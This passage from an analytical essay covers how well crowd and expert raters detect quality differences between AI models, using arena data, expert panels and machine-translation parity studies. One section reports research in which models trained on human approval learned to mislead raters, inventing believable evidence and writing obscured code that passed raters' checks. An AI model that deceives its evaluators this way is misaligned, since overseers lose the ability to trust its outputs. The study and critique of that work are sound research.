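where g is A's score minus B's and m is their average quality. A negative b₂ would mean that raters become less sensitive as quality rises. The gap and the midpoint have to be multiplied together. By itself, a midpoint term would make raters favour whichever answer happened to be called A.

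Even if they had reported this, 90 pairs would probably be too few to detect a moderate effect. Splitting the pairs into a better and a worse half leaves 90 choices in each. For a test to have 90% power, the proportion correct would have to differ between the halves by about 22 percentage points, say 79% against 57%. This calculation treats the choices as independent, so the difference needed is probably larger.

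The scale also depends on an AI judge, so when a person disagrees with the scale, the person may be right. Underwood and colleagues did use true known-answer pairs to test the AI judge for the 520 simpler questions, an earlier model called Claude Sonnet 4.6. When it compared a correct answer with one that people had labelled wrong, it failed to prefer the correct one 2.7% of the time. When both answers were correct, it picked a winner about 8% of the time instead of calling a tie. The 2.7% figure understates the judge's error rate because the researchers had moved questions with an error rate above 25% to the partial-credit group. Human raters could take the same test, and the pairs with two correct answers would show how often they report a difference that isn't there.

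The benchmark also includes a weakened version of GPT-5.4. Underwood and colleagues gave it the right questions with the wrong historical settings, and its score for writing passages fell from 68.0 to 54.3 out of 100. By their conversion from scores to preference rates, people should prefer the answers written with the correct setting about 57% of the time. Detecting this preference reliably would take about 560 votes.

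### Arena's factuality audit

Arena has applied an independent check to far more votes. In July 2026, it introduced an optional version of its text and search leaderboards that accounts for factual accuracy. Arena samples contests at random, splits each answer into individual claims, and keeps the objective ones that can be checked on the web. AI agents then search for evidence and estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena adjusts these probabilities using a set of claims with verified labels.

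If t_A and t_B are the average probabilities for the two answers, the factuality result for A is

1 / (1 + e^(−(t_A − t_B)/T))

The result is 0.5 if the averages are equal and approaches 1 as A's advantage grows. Arena chose the constant T so that these results vary about as much as human votes do. When only one answer contains checkable claims, that answer ties if the claims are true overall and loses if they are false. If neither does, the contest doesn't count towards factuality. Arena then finds the scores that best fit both the votes and the factuality results, giving factuality a weight of 25% by default.

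The audit covered over 2 million claims, including more than 1.3 million from roughly 130,000 text contests. Text answers contained five checkable claims on average, and 87% of the claims were true. If errors were independent, about half of answers with five claims would contain at least one false claim.

Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' preference scores and their factuality scores. Most of the models that voters ranked highest lost points as Arena gave factuality more weight. OpenAI's and SpaceXAI's models tended to rise or stay level, while Anthropic's and Google's fell or stayed level. Meta's muse-spark-1.1 and Baidu's ernie-5.1 dropped sharply.

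The weak correlation is good evidence that preference scores are a poor guide to accuracy. The falling scores at the top add less evidence than they seem to. When two measures are weakly related, models with extreme scores on one will usually be closer to average on the other. If the correlation were 0.2, we would expect a model two standard deviations above average on preference to be only 0.4 standard deviations above average on factuality. The best-liked models would therefore lose points even if voters were not attracted to false claims.

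The audit also doesn't settle whether voters miss errors or notice them and care more about something else. For a better test, Arena could take individual contests in which one answer is much more accurate and both are about the same length, and count how often voters chose the more accurate one. Plotting this rate against the difference in accuracy would give a psychometric function for real voters. Even 1% of the audited text contests would be enough to estimate a single proportion to within about three percentage points.

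There are two objections to using factuality as a check on voters. The checker is automated and may apply standards that no reader would, and people want more from an answer than true statements. In *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), Arena concedes that its checker is "very pedantic". It thinks people would prefer a helpful, detailed answer that is 90% true to an entirely true one that contains very little, unless the stakes are extremely high. It also points out that a model could avoid all false claims by making no claims. This is why human votes keep three-quarters of the weight.

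Arena defends automated fact-checking by arguing that models are increasingly better than people at checking facts, and that it has calibrated its checker. Calibration means that about 80% of the claims the checker gives an 80% probability turn out to be true. A calibrated checker can still make errors that affect some models more than others, for instance if it is worse at finding evidence for obscure claims and one model makes more of them. The average also gives every claim equal weight, so a wrong drug dose counts as much as a wrong publication date. Before treating a voter's choice as a mistake, an evaluator should have people verify a sample of the errors the checker flags and judge whether they matter.

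### When raters favour the wrong answer

Raters can do worse than chance if the wrong answer is more convincing. The best-known evidence comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which examined what happens when training rewards a model for pleasing its judges. The models were small, dated from around 2023, and were far weaker than today's.

In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers knew which options were correct and could test the programs. They trained the models with automatic stand-ins for human approval, one of them trained on Arena votes. Then 35 people recruited through the freelance site Upwork had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes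 to judge each program.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, learned from Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, learned from judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

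Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. The trained reading model made more consistent arguments for its wrong answers and invented more believable evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs often passed the few tests that raters tried. The raters didn't seem to be putting in less effort, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and tested them a little more.

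*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) reports serious problems with the training. The code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the reading questions could not be answered, and the reward models were never given the passages. The model therefore had little chance to learn to be correct, but could still learn to sound convincing. The code also cut short around a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task.

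Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment that used Arena votes, but they used full passages and a newer model, and let it reason before answering. This time accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages short again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy hardly rose above chance, which suggests that most of the gain came from access to the passage. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. They accept that training on human approval can teach models to mislead people, but their result undermines the claim that ordinary training did so in the original experiment.

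The human judgments from 2024 are still useful, because the raters had the full passage and the errors were real. But a passage averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,800 words, which takes most people far longer than three minutes to read. Some of the raters' mistakes may therefore reflect the time limit. An evaluator could test this by giving a random half of the raters unlimited time.

In more recent work, people have also approved wrong answers from newer models. *Human-AI Interaction* (2026) asked students to judge AI answers to questions about digital logic circuits. On seven questions, none of the models matched the official solution, yet 68% of the students' judgments labelled an incorrect answer correct. This can't be turned into a d′, because there were no correct answers for comparison. When raters judge one answer at a time, sensitivity is

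d′ = z(share of correct answers approved) − z(share of incorrect answers approved)

Students who approved 68% of both correct and incorrect answers would have a d′ of zero. If they approved 95% of correct answers and 68% of incorrect ones, their d′ would be about 1.2, and their main fault would be leniency.

A pairwise test avoids this problem and can also reveal a negative d′. After training with the second reward in the table, the raters in Wen and colleagues' study chose the correct option only 41.5% of the time, a d′ of about −0.3. Collecting more votes on each answer would not help. As *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* explains, if each person is right with probability p, a majority of three is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. If every question were equally misleading, a majority of three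 such raters would be right 37% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 4%.

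## Comparing crowd verdicts with expert verdicts

Known-answer pairs only work when someone can establish in advance which answer is better. Legal briefs and reviews of the research on a new material have no answer key, so evaluators have to rely on specialists. Suppose crowd raters split evenly over many votes on two models' answers, but specialists who judge the same answers independently keep choosing the same model. The answers must then differ in a way that the specialists notice and the crowd raters either miss or don't care about.

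### Varying the prompts and the raters separately

This reasoning requires both groups to judge the same answers. In an open arena they don't, because visitors vote on answers to their own prompts. A cardiologist might ask how two heart drugs interact, while someone else asks which exercises are good for a sore knee. If cardiologists' votes separate two models and other people's votes don't, the cause could be the cardiologists' knowledge or the difficulty of their questions.

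An evaluator can separate the two with a crossed design, in which both groups of raters compare the same stored answers from two models to a set of ordinary prompts and a set of hard ones. The table shows model A's share of the decisive votes in three situations, using invented numbers.

| Situation | Crowd, ordinary prompts | Crowd, hard prompts | Experts, ordinary prompts | Experts, hard prompts |
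|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is better on hard prompts, and everyone can tell | 52% | 67% | 52% | 67% |
| A is better on hard prompts, and only experts can tell | 52% | 51% | 52% | 67% |
| Experts favour A on every kind of prompt | 52% | 52% | 66% | 67% |

Comparing only the crowd's votes on ordinary prompts with the experts' votes on hard ones gives 52% and 67% in every row, which isn't enough to tell the three situations apart. The third row is itself ambiguous, because the experts may notice more than the crowd or may want something different.

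The most useful comparison is between the crowd and the experts on hard prompts. In the second row they differ by 16 percentage points, and detecting a gap of that size with 90% power takes about 205 decisive votes from each group. Showing that the groups differ more on hard prompts than on ordinary ones takes about 410 votes in each of the four cells, because the noise in all four shares adds up.

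Neither test shows that the crowd cannot tell the models apart. With 205 votes, an observed share of 51% is compatible with a true share anywhere from 44% to 58%. An equivalence test requires about 1,100 votes to show that the true share is within five percentage points of 50%, even if it is exactly 50%. Crowd votes are much cheaper than expert votes, so it makes sense to collect more of them.

### Hiding the author and equalising the time

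Raters who recognise a model may vote on its reputation, and hiding the names doesn't always prevent this. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI had professionals grade AI models' work. They removed model names from the files but left the style and content alone, and they warn that graders may still have guessed the source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok.

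In *SciArena*, an arena for questions about scientific literature, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told the models to write plain text, then had another AI model standardise the formatting. This removes some clues to each model's identity, but the rewrite can change the content, so the evaluator should check a sample for changes. It would also help to ask raters after each vote which model they think wrote each answer. If experts guess correctly much more often than chance, their preferences could come from recognising the models.

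Loading time may also influence raters' choices. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes an arena built into a chat application, where users tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may associate a longer wait with more thorough work. Showing two stored answers at the same time avoids the problem.

Experts and crowd raters should also have the same time and tools. GDPval's graders averaged over an hour per comparison. If specialists with an hour and a search engine outperform volunteers who spend a minute, the volunteers may only need more time. Randomly varying the time limit within each group would show how much of the gap comes from time spent.

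### Checking that the experts know the subject

Self-reported expertise can be almost useless for predicting how accurate people's judgments are. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, asked 73 people to decide whether "they" in Reddit comments referred to a group, a generic person or one specific person. Through the recruitment site Prolific, Hartmann hired 41 people who listed skills in "English language" and 25 who did not. The 41 self-declared experts were right 68.5% of the time, and the other 25 recruits were right 69.0% of the time.

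Hartmann suspects that the site's label was too vague to pick out people who had studied linguistics. Seven local students, whom Hartmann chose for their performance in linguistics classes, averaged 80.8%, although English was not their first language. With so few students, the difference from the crowdworkers was not statistically significant (p = 0.104), so the result is only suggestive. Two of the students had also taken a course on gender and sexuality in English. The task was to sort pronouns, not to compare chatbots, but there is no obvious reason why self-description would be a better way to find experts for comparing chatbots.

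GDPval required its experts to have at least four years' experience in the occupation and to complete a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. These checks show that someone has done the job, but the evaluator could also test whether they can judge answers by giving them pairs from the same field where the better answer is already known. With 20 pairs and a pass mark of 16, a rater who guesses has a 0.6% chance of passing, one who is right 70% of the time has about a 25% chance, and one who is right 90% of the time has a 96% chance.

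The evaluator should not then use the same pairs to estimate how good the panel is. Hartmann also formed a group by excluding people who had failed attention-check items, then keeping the more accurate half of the rest. The group averaged 78.5% accuracy, but some of its members had probably been lucky. Each person judged 48 items, so the score of someone with a true accuracy of 69% would typically be off by about seven points. Testing the group on new items would show how much of its advantage was real.

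### The 2024 check of Chatbot Arena's voters

In 2024, LMSYS randomly chose 160 contests that the crowd had judged between GPT-4 Turbo and either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5 Turbo. It had graduate students at the University of California, Berkeley, judge the same answers again without knowing which model wrote which. The students, whom LMSYS called experts, checked facts with search engines and spent three to five minutes on each contest. Because both groups judged the same answers, differences between their verdicts can't come from the prompts.

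The crowd agreed with the individual experts in 73% to 83% of cases, and LMSYS concluded that the votes were of decent quality. But GPT-4 Turbo won most contests, so raters would often agree by chance. The last column shows the agreement expected by chance for each pair of raters, assuming no ties.

| Opponent of GPT-4 Turbo | Raters compared | Observed agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
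| Llama-2-13B | Crowd and expert 1 | 72.8% | 75% |
| Llama-2-13B | Crowd and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73% |
| Llama-2-13B | Experts 1 and 2 | 89.8% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Crowd and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Crowd and expert 2 | 83.1% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Experts 1 and 2 | 79.4% | 76% |

The study is good evidence that the crowd and the experts chose the same overall winner, but weak evidence that they agreed about particular answers. Ties would change the expected figures somewhat, but probably not enough to change this conclusion.

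The win rates are more informative about sensitivity. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against Llama-2-13B was 81.2% with the crowd and 89.4% and 86.9% with the two experts. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, it was 76.3% with the crowd and 82.5% and 89.4% with the experts. When these rates are converted to d′, a measure of sensitivity, the crowd scores between 57% and 79% of an expert's value, depending on the opponent and the expert. If crowd raters have about 70% of experts' sensitivity, they need roughly twice as many votes to detect the same difference, which an arena can easily supply.

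That ratio may not hold for today's models. GPT-4 Turbo was far ahead of both opponents, many of whose mistakes were probably easy to spot. Five minutes with a search engine may also not be enough to find the errors in a current model's answer to a research question.

### Arena's expert category

Arena introduced an expert leaderboard in November 2025. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares it with the general one using data from 1 December 2025. On general prompts, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1,460 and Grok 4.1 scored 1,465. On expert prompts, Claude Opus 4.5 rose to 1,545 and Grok 4.1 fell to 1,440. This difference could mean that the crowd misses a great deal, though it may not be proof.

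| Leaderboard | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grok 4.1 | Predicted win rate of Claude Opus 4.5 | Decisive votes needed to detect the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,460 | 1,465 | 49% | about 51,000 |
| Expert | 1,545 | 1,440 | 65% | about 120 |

This result is very useful for anyone choosing between these two models for difficult work. LMArena attributes it to experts' higher standards, and defines a model's "expert advantage" as how much better or worse it performs with experts than with general users. But the category includes only the hardest prompts from expert users, so in terms of the crossed design, LMArena has compared the crowd on ordinary prompts with experts on hard ones. All three situations in the earlier table would produce the same pattern.

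There is some evidence that harder prompts would be enough to tell models apart without selecting expert raters. LMArena looked at 139 models, including 42 "thinking" models that reason at length before answering. The median thinking model scored 15 points higher on the expert leaderboard than on the general one, while the median for the other models was nine points lower. Scale AI found a similar pattern without selecting expert voters. When it compared versions of Claude that differed only in whether they used extended thinking, the thinking versions won more often on difficult prompts but had little advantage on easier ones. People who ask difficult questions may also know more, so this comparison doesn't completely separate the effect of the prompts from the effect of the raters' knowledge.

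The Claude–Grok pair is also an extreme example. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 85 points, the most of all 139 models, while Grok 4.1 was among the models that lost points. A leaderboard that ranks models by a different ability will always separate some pairs with similar scores and bring other pairs closer together. To show that the expert category separates models better in general, LMArena would have to compare the gaps between all the leading models on both leaderboards, allowing for wider confidence intervals on the expert one because it has fewer votes.

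Arena could test the missing combinations of prompts and voters without recruiting anyone new. It could show randomly chosen visitors stored answers to expert prompts and check whether Claude Opus 4.5 still wins 65% of decisive votes. If it does, the prompts explain the change, but if the visitors split evenly, the voters must matter too.

### How much a voter's profession changes the result

Scale AI's arena, Showdown, has better information about its voters. It limits each person to one verified account. Users can skip a comparison before they see the answers, and about 60% of them have voted three times or fewer, so a few enthusiasts don't dominate the results. But its voters are more educated than the general public. About 89% have a college degree, and more than half have an advanced or professional one.

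In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used job titles from users' résumés to sort 108,176 Showdown contests by profession. They found that knowing the voter's profession made the vote easier to predict, even after they allowed for the topic of the prompt. Their test statistic was 304.65. If profession made no difference, the statistic would average 209, the number of extra parameters in the calculation, and would almost never be this high.

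With so many votes, though, even a tiny effect is statistically significant. If profession shifts the probability that a model wins by ε, each vote adds about 4ε² to the statistic. An excess of 96 across 108,176 votes implies a typical shift of about 1.5 percentage points, or ten Arena points. This is a rough average over all models and professions, and some shifts are certainly larger. Gu and colleagues found that, in 32,535 coding contests, software engineers rated all four Claude 4.5 models noticeably higher than other users did.

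Part of the shift could still come from the prompts, because prompts on the same topic can differ in difficulty. In their own fields, 61.2% of medical professionals' prompts and 50.7% of legal professionals' prompts were highly difficult, much higher shares than among other users' prompts on the same subjects. This gap was smaller for software, so the coding result is somewhat better evidence that the voters themselves differ. But engineers also ask about different things. Together with data and IT specialists, they wrote half of the prompts about setting up and managing large-scale server infrastructure, compared with 30% of technology prompts overall.

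### What specialist panels have found

GDPval is the most demanding of the recent expert evaluations. It covers 44 occupations, and its tasks take a professional seven hours on average. In the 2025 study, graders from the relevant occupation compared work by seven AI models with work by a human professional on 220 tasks. Each model attempted every task three times, and three people graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons and roughly 2,000 hours of expert time per model.

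The experts in Patwardhan and colleagues' study could clearly tell models apart. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the human's work in 47.6% of comparisons. GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy, while Claude was stronger on layout and appearance. The experts' votes therefore reflected presentation as well as accuracy, though good formatting is part of the job in a slide deck for a client. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its formatting and correctness more thoroughly, its win rate rose by five percentage points.

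Professional graders and arena voters have sometimes ranked newer models in a different order. *Introducing GPT-5.5*, published by OpenAI, reports that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of comparisons on GDPval, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 with 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 67.3%. According to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, GPT-5.5 ranked seventh on Arena's text leaderboard on 27 April 2026, and Claude Opus models held the top places in most categories. This is another comparison in which both the task and the raters differ, because GDPval tasks require finished documents and spreadsheets while Arena's users mostly chat. The disagreement therefore doesn't show that the crowd failed to recognise the better model.

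On SciArena, researchers ask questions and compare two answers that cite scientific papers. Its first 102 voters had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour of training. Both models work from the same 30 retrieved passages, so neither can win by finding better sources.

Zhao and colleagues estimated how strongly different features of an answer were associated with winning experts' votes, and compared the results with those from Search Arena, which is open to the general public.

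| Feature of the answer | SciArena | Search Arena |
|---|---|---|
| More citations | 0.039 | 0.209 |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.155 | 0.29 |
| Citations that are irrelevant (or, in SciArena, contradict the claim) | −0.154 | 0.27 |
| Greater length | 0.141 | 0.33 |

A positive number means that answers with more of the feature tend to win. Irrelevant citations helped almost as much as relevant ones in Search Arena, but they hurt in SciArena. We would expect this if researchers check whether a source supports the claim and the general public mostly doesn't. However, the two arenas have different prompts, models and layouts, and an AI model classified SciArena's citations. Showing the same answers to both groups would settle whether the raters cause the difference.

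SciArena's voters also called fewer ties. About 8% of its 20,832 votes were ties and 3% were "both bad", compared with 19% and 17% in the Arena data that Chen and colleagues studied. This may only mean that the SciArena voters' training made them more willing to pick a winner.

*MedArena* (2026), an arena for clinicians, had collected 1,571 votes from 357 credentialed participants by November 2025. Of these participants, 62% had at least five years of licensed experience. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking came first, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Surprisingly, GPT-4o ranked above OpenAI's reasoning model o1, so the clinicians may have valued something other than careful reasoning.

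The votes are too few to say much about close pairs. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so each pair has about 24 votes on average, enough to reliably detect only a margin of about 0.33. Pooling the votes helps, but each model still took part in only about 260 contests, which implies a confidence interval of roughly ±40 points. SciArena has a milder version of the same problem. Its leader, o3, was 25 points ahead of Claude 4.1 Opus, which had 341 votes, but the gap was only about 1.2 times its standard error.

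### Professional writers against general readers

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) comes closest to isolating the effect of rater expertise, although it compares AI-written fiction with human-written fiction rather than the outputs of two AI models. The study collected 10,920 judgments from 28 people with postgraduate training in creative writing and 516 general readers with a college education. Both groups compared human and AI excerpts and chose which was more faithful to an author's style and which was better written. The study then tested whether the preference for human or AI writing differed between the groups.

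The results below are for AI models that worked from a prompt alone, with no extra training on the author's books. An odds ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio below 1 means readers preferred the human writer.

| Question | Trained writers: odds ratio | Trained writers: kappa | General readers: odds ratio | General readers: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More faithful to the author's style | 0.16 | 0.58 | 1.06 | 0.10 |
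| Better written | 0.13 | 0.41 | 1.82 | 0.08 |

The result for style is very close to the pattern that would reveal a judge ceiling. General readers showed no preference, and the 95% interval of 0.90 to 1.25 rules out all but a small one, so a shortage of votes doesn't explain the result. The trained writers strongly favoured the human excerpts and agreed fairly well with each other. It's hard to attribute the whole difference to taste, because resemblance to a particular author's work is partly a question of fact.

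On quality, however, general readers favoured the AI, choosing its excerpts in 50% to 62% of trials depending on the model. They evidently noticed something and liked it. The same people may therefore have missed one difference and disagreed with the experts about another. An evaluator who asked only which excerpt was better would have confused missing a difference with disagreeing about it.

### How far experts agree with each other

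Experts can't provide a reliable standard if they contradict each other. These studies measured agreement in different ways and on different kinds of pairs, so their figures don't show which panel was best.

| Study | Experts | Agreement between two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Professionals in the same occupation | 70.8%, with half credit when only one calls a tie |
| Zhao and colleagues | Researchers in closely related fields | 82% (kappa 0.76) |
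| LMSYS | Graduate students with search engines | 79.4% and 89.8% |
| *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* | Trained writers | Kappa 0.58 for style, 0.41 for quality |

GDPval's graders agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easiest to distinguish from a professional's. Some of this agreement is due to chance, which also inflated agreement in the 2024 study. If a model wins 10% of comparisons, ties 5% and loses 85%, two graders judging at random in those proportions would score 78% on GDPval's measure. For a model close to the human standard, they would score only about 51%. Agreement will therefore tend to fall as models improve, even if graders stay equally skilled.

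Two experts agree 70.8% of the time, so a single expert's verdict is fairly noisy. Ignoring ties, two experts would agree this often if every comparison split experts 82–18. A majority of three experts would then match the prevailing expert opinion about 91% of the time, and a majority of five about 96%. These figures assume that every comparison is equally clear, but some will split experts evenly, and more votes won't produce a consensus on those.

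SciArena shows that experts can disagree without being careless. Researchers who judged the same pair of answers again after at least two weeks gave the same verdict 94% of the time, compared with 68% in the earlier retest of people comparing personalised answers. Two different researchers agreed only 82% of the time. If they had always favoured the same answer and only noise made their votes differ, they should also have agreed about 94% of the time. By a rough calculation that ignores ties, they favoured different answers on about one pair in seven. Some of these differences may reflect what each researcher wanted from the answer, and some may be error by one of them.

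Expertise is also narrow. A physicist may be a non-expert in biology, and a laser specialist may not follow an argument about black holes. When three members of the SciArena team reviewed 150 votes from the site's public users, they could not assess 17 because they didn't know the subject well enough. They considered 98 of the other 133 votes clearly reasonable, 23 debatable and 12 wrong.

Experts can therefore have a judge ceiling too. If the crowd and the experts both split evenly on hard prompts, the answers may be equally good, or they may be too hard for either group to judge. To check, the evaluator can give the experts pairs of similar difficulty with known answers. If they do well on those, their even split is better evidence that the models are equal. The evaluator should also collect each expert's verdict before any discussion, because experts who see each other's ratings may converge,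 as they seem to have done in SummEval.

### When experts want something different

The strongest objection to using experts as a standard is that their tastes may differ from those of the people who use the models. A programmer might prefer three lines of code with no explanation, which would be useless to a beginner. Beginners who choose a longer answer that explains the code haven't missed anything. An arena meant to measure what ordinary users like would become less valid if it replaced their votes with programmers' votes.

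Research on creative writing gives this objection some support. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) compares six earlier studies. AI writing did better than human writing in the two studies with ordinary readers and worse in the two with literary experts. It did about as well as human writing in the other two, one with writing students and one with an AI judge. The studies also differed in their AI models and in the skill of their human writers, so the readers may not account for all of the contrast. But when the researchers grouped readers by what predicted their preferences, one group consisted largely of lay readers who valued accessible text and rich language. This suggests that the earlier studies conflict because different readers have different priorities.

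A retest can help show whether raters disagree because their tastes differ or because they cannot tell the outputs apart. The general readers in the fiction study hardly agreed with each other, with a kappa of about 0.1. The researchers consider this natural because readers have diverse tastes. If taste explains the disagreement, each reader should make much the same choices again a few weeks later.

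The evaluator can get more direct evidence by telling crowd raters what the experts noticed and letting them vote again. Suppose a specialist points out that answer B recommends twice the safe dose of a drug. Raters who then switch to A had missed something they care about, while those who understand the point and still prefer B have different priorities from the expert. Some raters may switch only out of deference to an expert, so the test needs a control. A random half of the raters could see a true criticism of B, and the other half an equally confident but false one. If A's share rises from 51% to 70% after true criticisms and to 58% after false ones, the 12-point difference comes from the content of the criticism. Detecting a difference that large takes about 365 votes in each half.

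The evaluator can also ask the experts to choose the answer that would best serve the person who wrote the prompt, rather than the one they would prefer for themselves. If the programmer then picks the longer explanation, the original disagreement was about taste. If the programmer still rejects it because the code fails on an empty file, anyone can check that claim by running the code.

Later results can settle some disagreements between crowds and experts that votes can't. A week after voting, users could report whether the program worked or whether the tax office accepted the form. If people who chose the answer experts rejected had more failures, their choice was probably not a harmless preference. This works less well for a short story, because there may be no later event that shows a reader was wrong.

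## How machine translation and speech synthesis met the same limit

Translation researchers encountered this problem several years before chatbot developers did. In 2018, crowd raters scored a machine's translations as highly as a professional translator's. Other researchers then retested the same translations with different raters, texts and instructions. In speech synthesis, where software reads text aloud, the rating scale itself may also hide differences that listeners can hear.

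### The 2018 claim of human parity

Translation researchers compare their systems every year at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue et al., 2018) reported that Microsoft's system had reached human parity on WMT's test set of news articles. The paper defined parity as no statistically significant difference between raters' scores for machine and human translations. Bilingual crowd workers saw one sentence and one translation at a time, and scored from 0 to 100 how accurately the translation conveyed the sentence's meaning. Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0 and the professional translator 68.5.

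These ratings came close to establishing that the two systems were equal, which a missing difference alone doesn't do. Each system had at least 1,827 scores, so a shortage of ratings doesn't explain the result. After adjusting for raters' individual habits, the gap was 0.017 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.08 if the scores were independent. The same raters scored Google's translation system 0.7 standard deviations lower, so they could tell good translations from weaker ones.

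### Changing the texts, the raters and the context

The choice of test sentences was part of the explanation. Half of the Chinese sentences had been translated from English, and translated text tends to be simpler. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed the crowd workers' scores. The human translation scored about five points higher than Microsoft's on sentences first written in Chinese, while the machine was slightly ahead on sentences first written in English. The evidence is borderline, with a p-value of 0.06 in the full analysis and below 0.05 for the Chinese originals alone, but it suggests that the crowd workers had noticed a difference that the easier sentences masked in the average score.

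Toral and colleagues also recruited two professional translators and three language-technology researchers as new raters, who ranked the human, Microsoft and Google translations with the neighbouring sentences visible. The table shows their results for text first written in Chinese. Like Bradley–Terry scores, the scores estimate strength from comparisons.

| Raters | Human | Microsoft | Google | Human's lead over Microsoft |
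|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional translators | 2.25 | 1.20 | −3.46 | 1.05 (significant) |
| Researchers | 1.32 | 0.94 | −2.27 | 0.38 (not significant) |

If the researchers were just noisier judges than the translators, all the gaps they found should shrink in the same proportion. The gap they found between Microsoft and Google was 69% of the translators' gap, but the gap they found between the human and Microsoft was only 37%. We would expect this if the two best translations were close to the researchers' judge ceiling. With five raters, the evidence is only suggestive. Native language may also matter, since all three researchers were native Chinese speakers and one of the translators was a native English speaker.

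Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, tested the effect of context by having professional translators choose between the human and machine versions of either single sentences or whole articles. Some saw the Chinese source and judged accuracy, while others saw only the English and judged fluency. A positive d′ in the table means the translators preferred the human version.

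| Question | Text shown | Chose machine | Tie | Chose human | d′ | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Sentence | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% | −0.15 | 0.14 |
| Accuracy | Article | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Fluency | Sentence | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Fluency | Article | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% | 0.54 | 0.32 |

When judging accuracy, the translators had no significant preference between the human and machine translations of single sentences, but they preferred the human version of whole articles. One article was about an app whose name the human always translated as "WeChat Move the Car". The machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different places. Someone who reads only one sentence can't see that the name changes.

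The accuracy result for single sentences comes from only two translators, because the researchers excluded two others who had already seen some of the articles. The remaining two chose the human translation in 46% of decisive votes on sentences and 58% on articles, a difference that is not quite statistically significant.

WMT provided stronger evidence in 2019, when it switched to original source texts and showed raters the surrounding document. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) reports that an English–Czech system that had beaten the human translator in 2018 lost in 2019. The human's lead in standardised scores was 11–22% when raters saw isolated sentences, 24% when they could also see the document, and 39% when they judged whole documents.

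The 2018 study risks circular reasoning because it assumed that human translation was still better and treated a stronger preference for it as a sign of better judgement. By that standard, a method that biased raters towards the human would look like an improvement. The 2020 paper therefore adds a separate check, in which a bilingual author classified the errors in 150 sentences without knowing who had translated them. With each type of error counted once per sentence, the machine had 237 and the human 129. This is one person's count, but it supports the view that the original evaluation had missed real differences.

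The choice of human translator mattered too. A second professional translation, which an agency had edited heavily for fluency, contained 177 errors. When translators judged the accuracy of whole articles, they favoured it over the machine translation by only 50% to 41%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The first warning in this case was the even score. Tie rates would have been little help. On accuracy they hardly moved when a preference appeared, and on fluency they rose even though sensitivity also rose. They also varied widely between raters: in 104 sentences, one fluency rater called 4 ties and another called 32. Agreement between raters on accuracy didn't change either. The translators passed an attention check, failing to reject a translation with most of its words scrambled in only 6 of 168 cases. This shows that they were reading carefully, but not that they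 could tell two good translations apart.

### When professionals marked the errors

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger comparison using translations from WMT 2020. For each of two language pairs, it covered ten sets of translations, two or three of them by humans. Crowd workers and professional translators scored them on the same 0-to-6 scale. Other professionals marked individual errors, with five penalty points for most major errors, one for most minor errors, and 25 for a passage too garbled to analyse.

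| | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd averages (0–6) | 4.83–5.11 | 4.85–5.31 |
| Professional averages (0–6) | 3.89–4.34 | 3.32–5.16 |
| Average penalty points (lower is better) | 3.43–5.85 | 0.75–2.99 |
| Rank correlation between crowd scores and penalty points | 0.32 | 0.90 |

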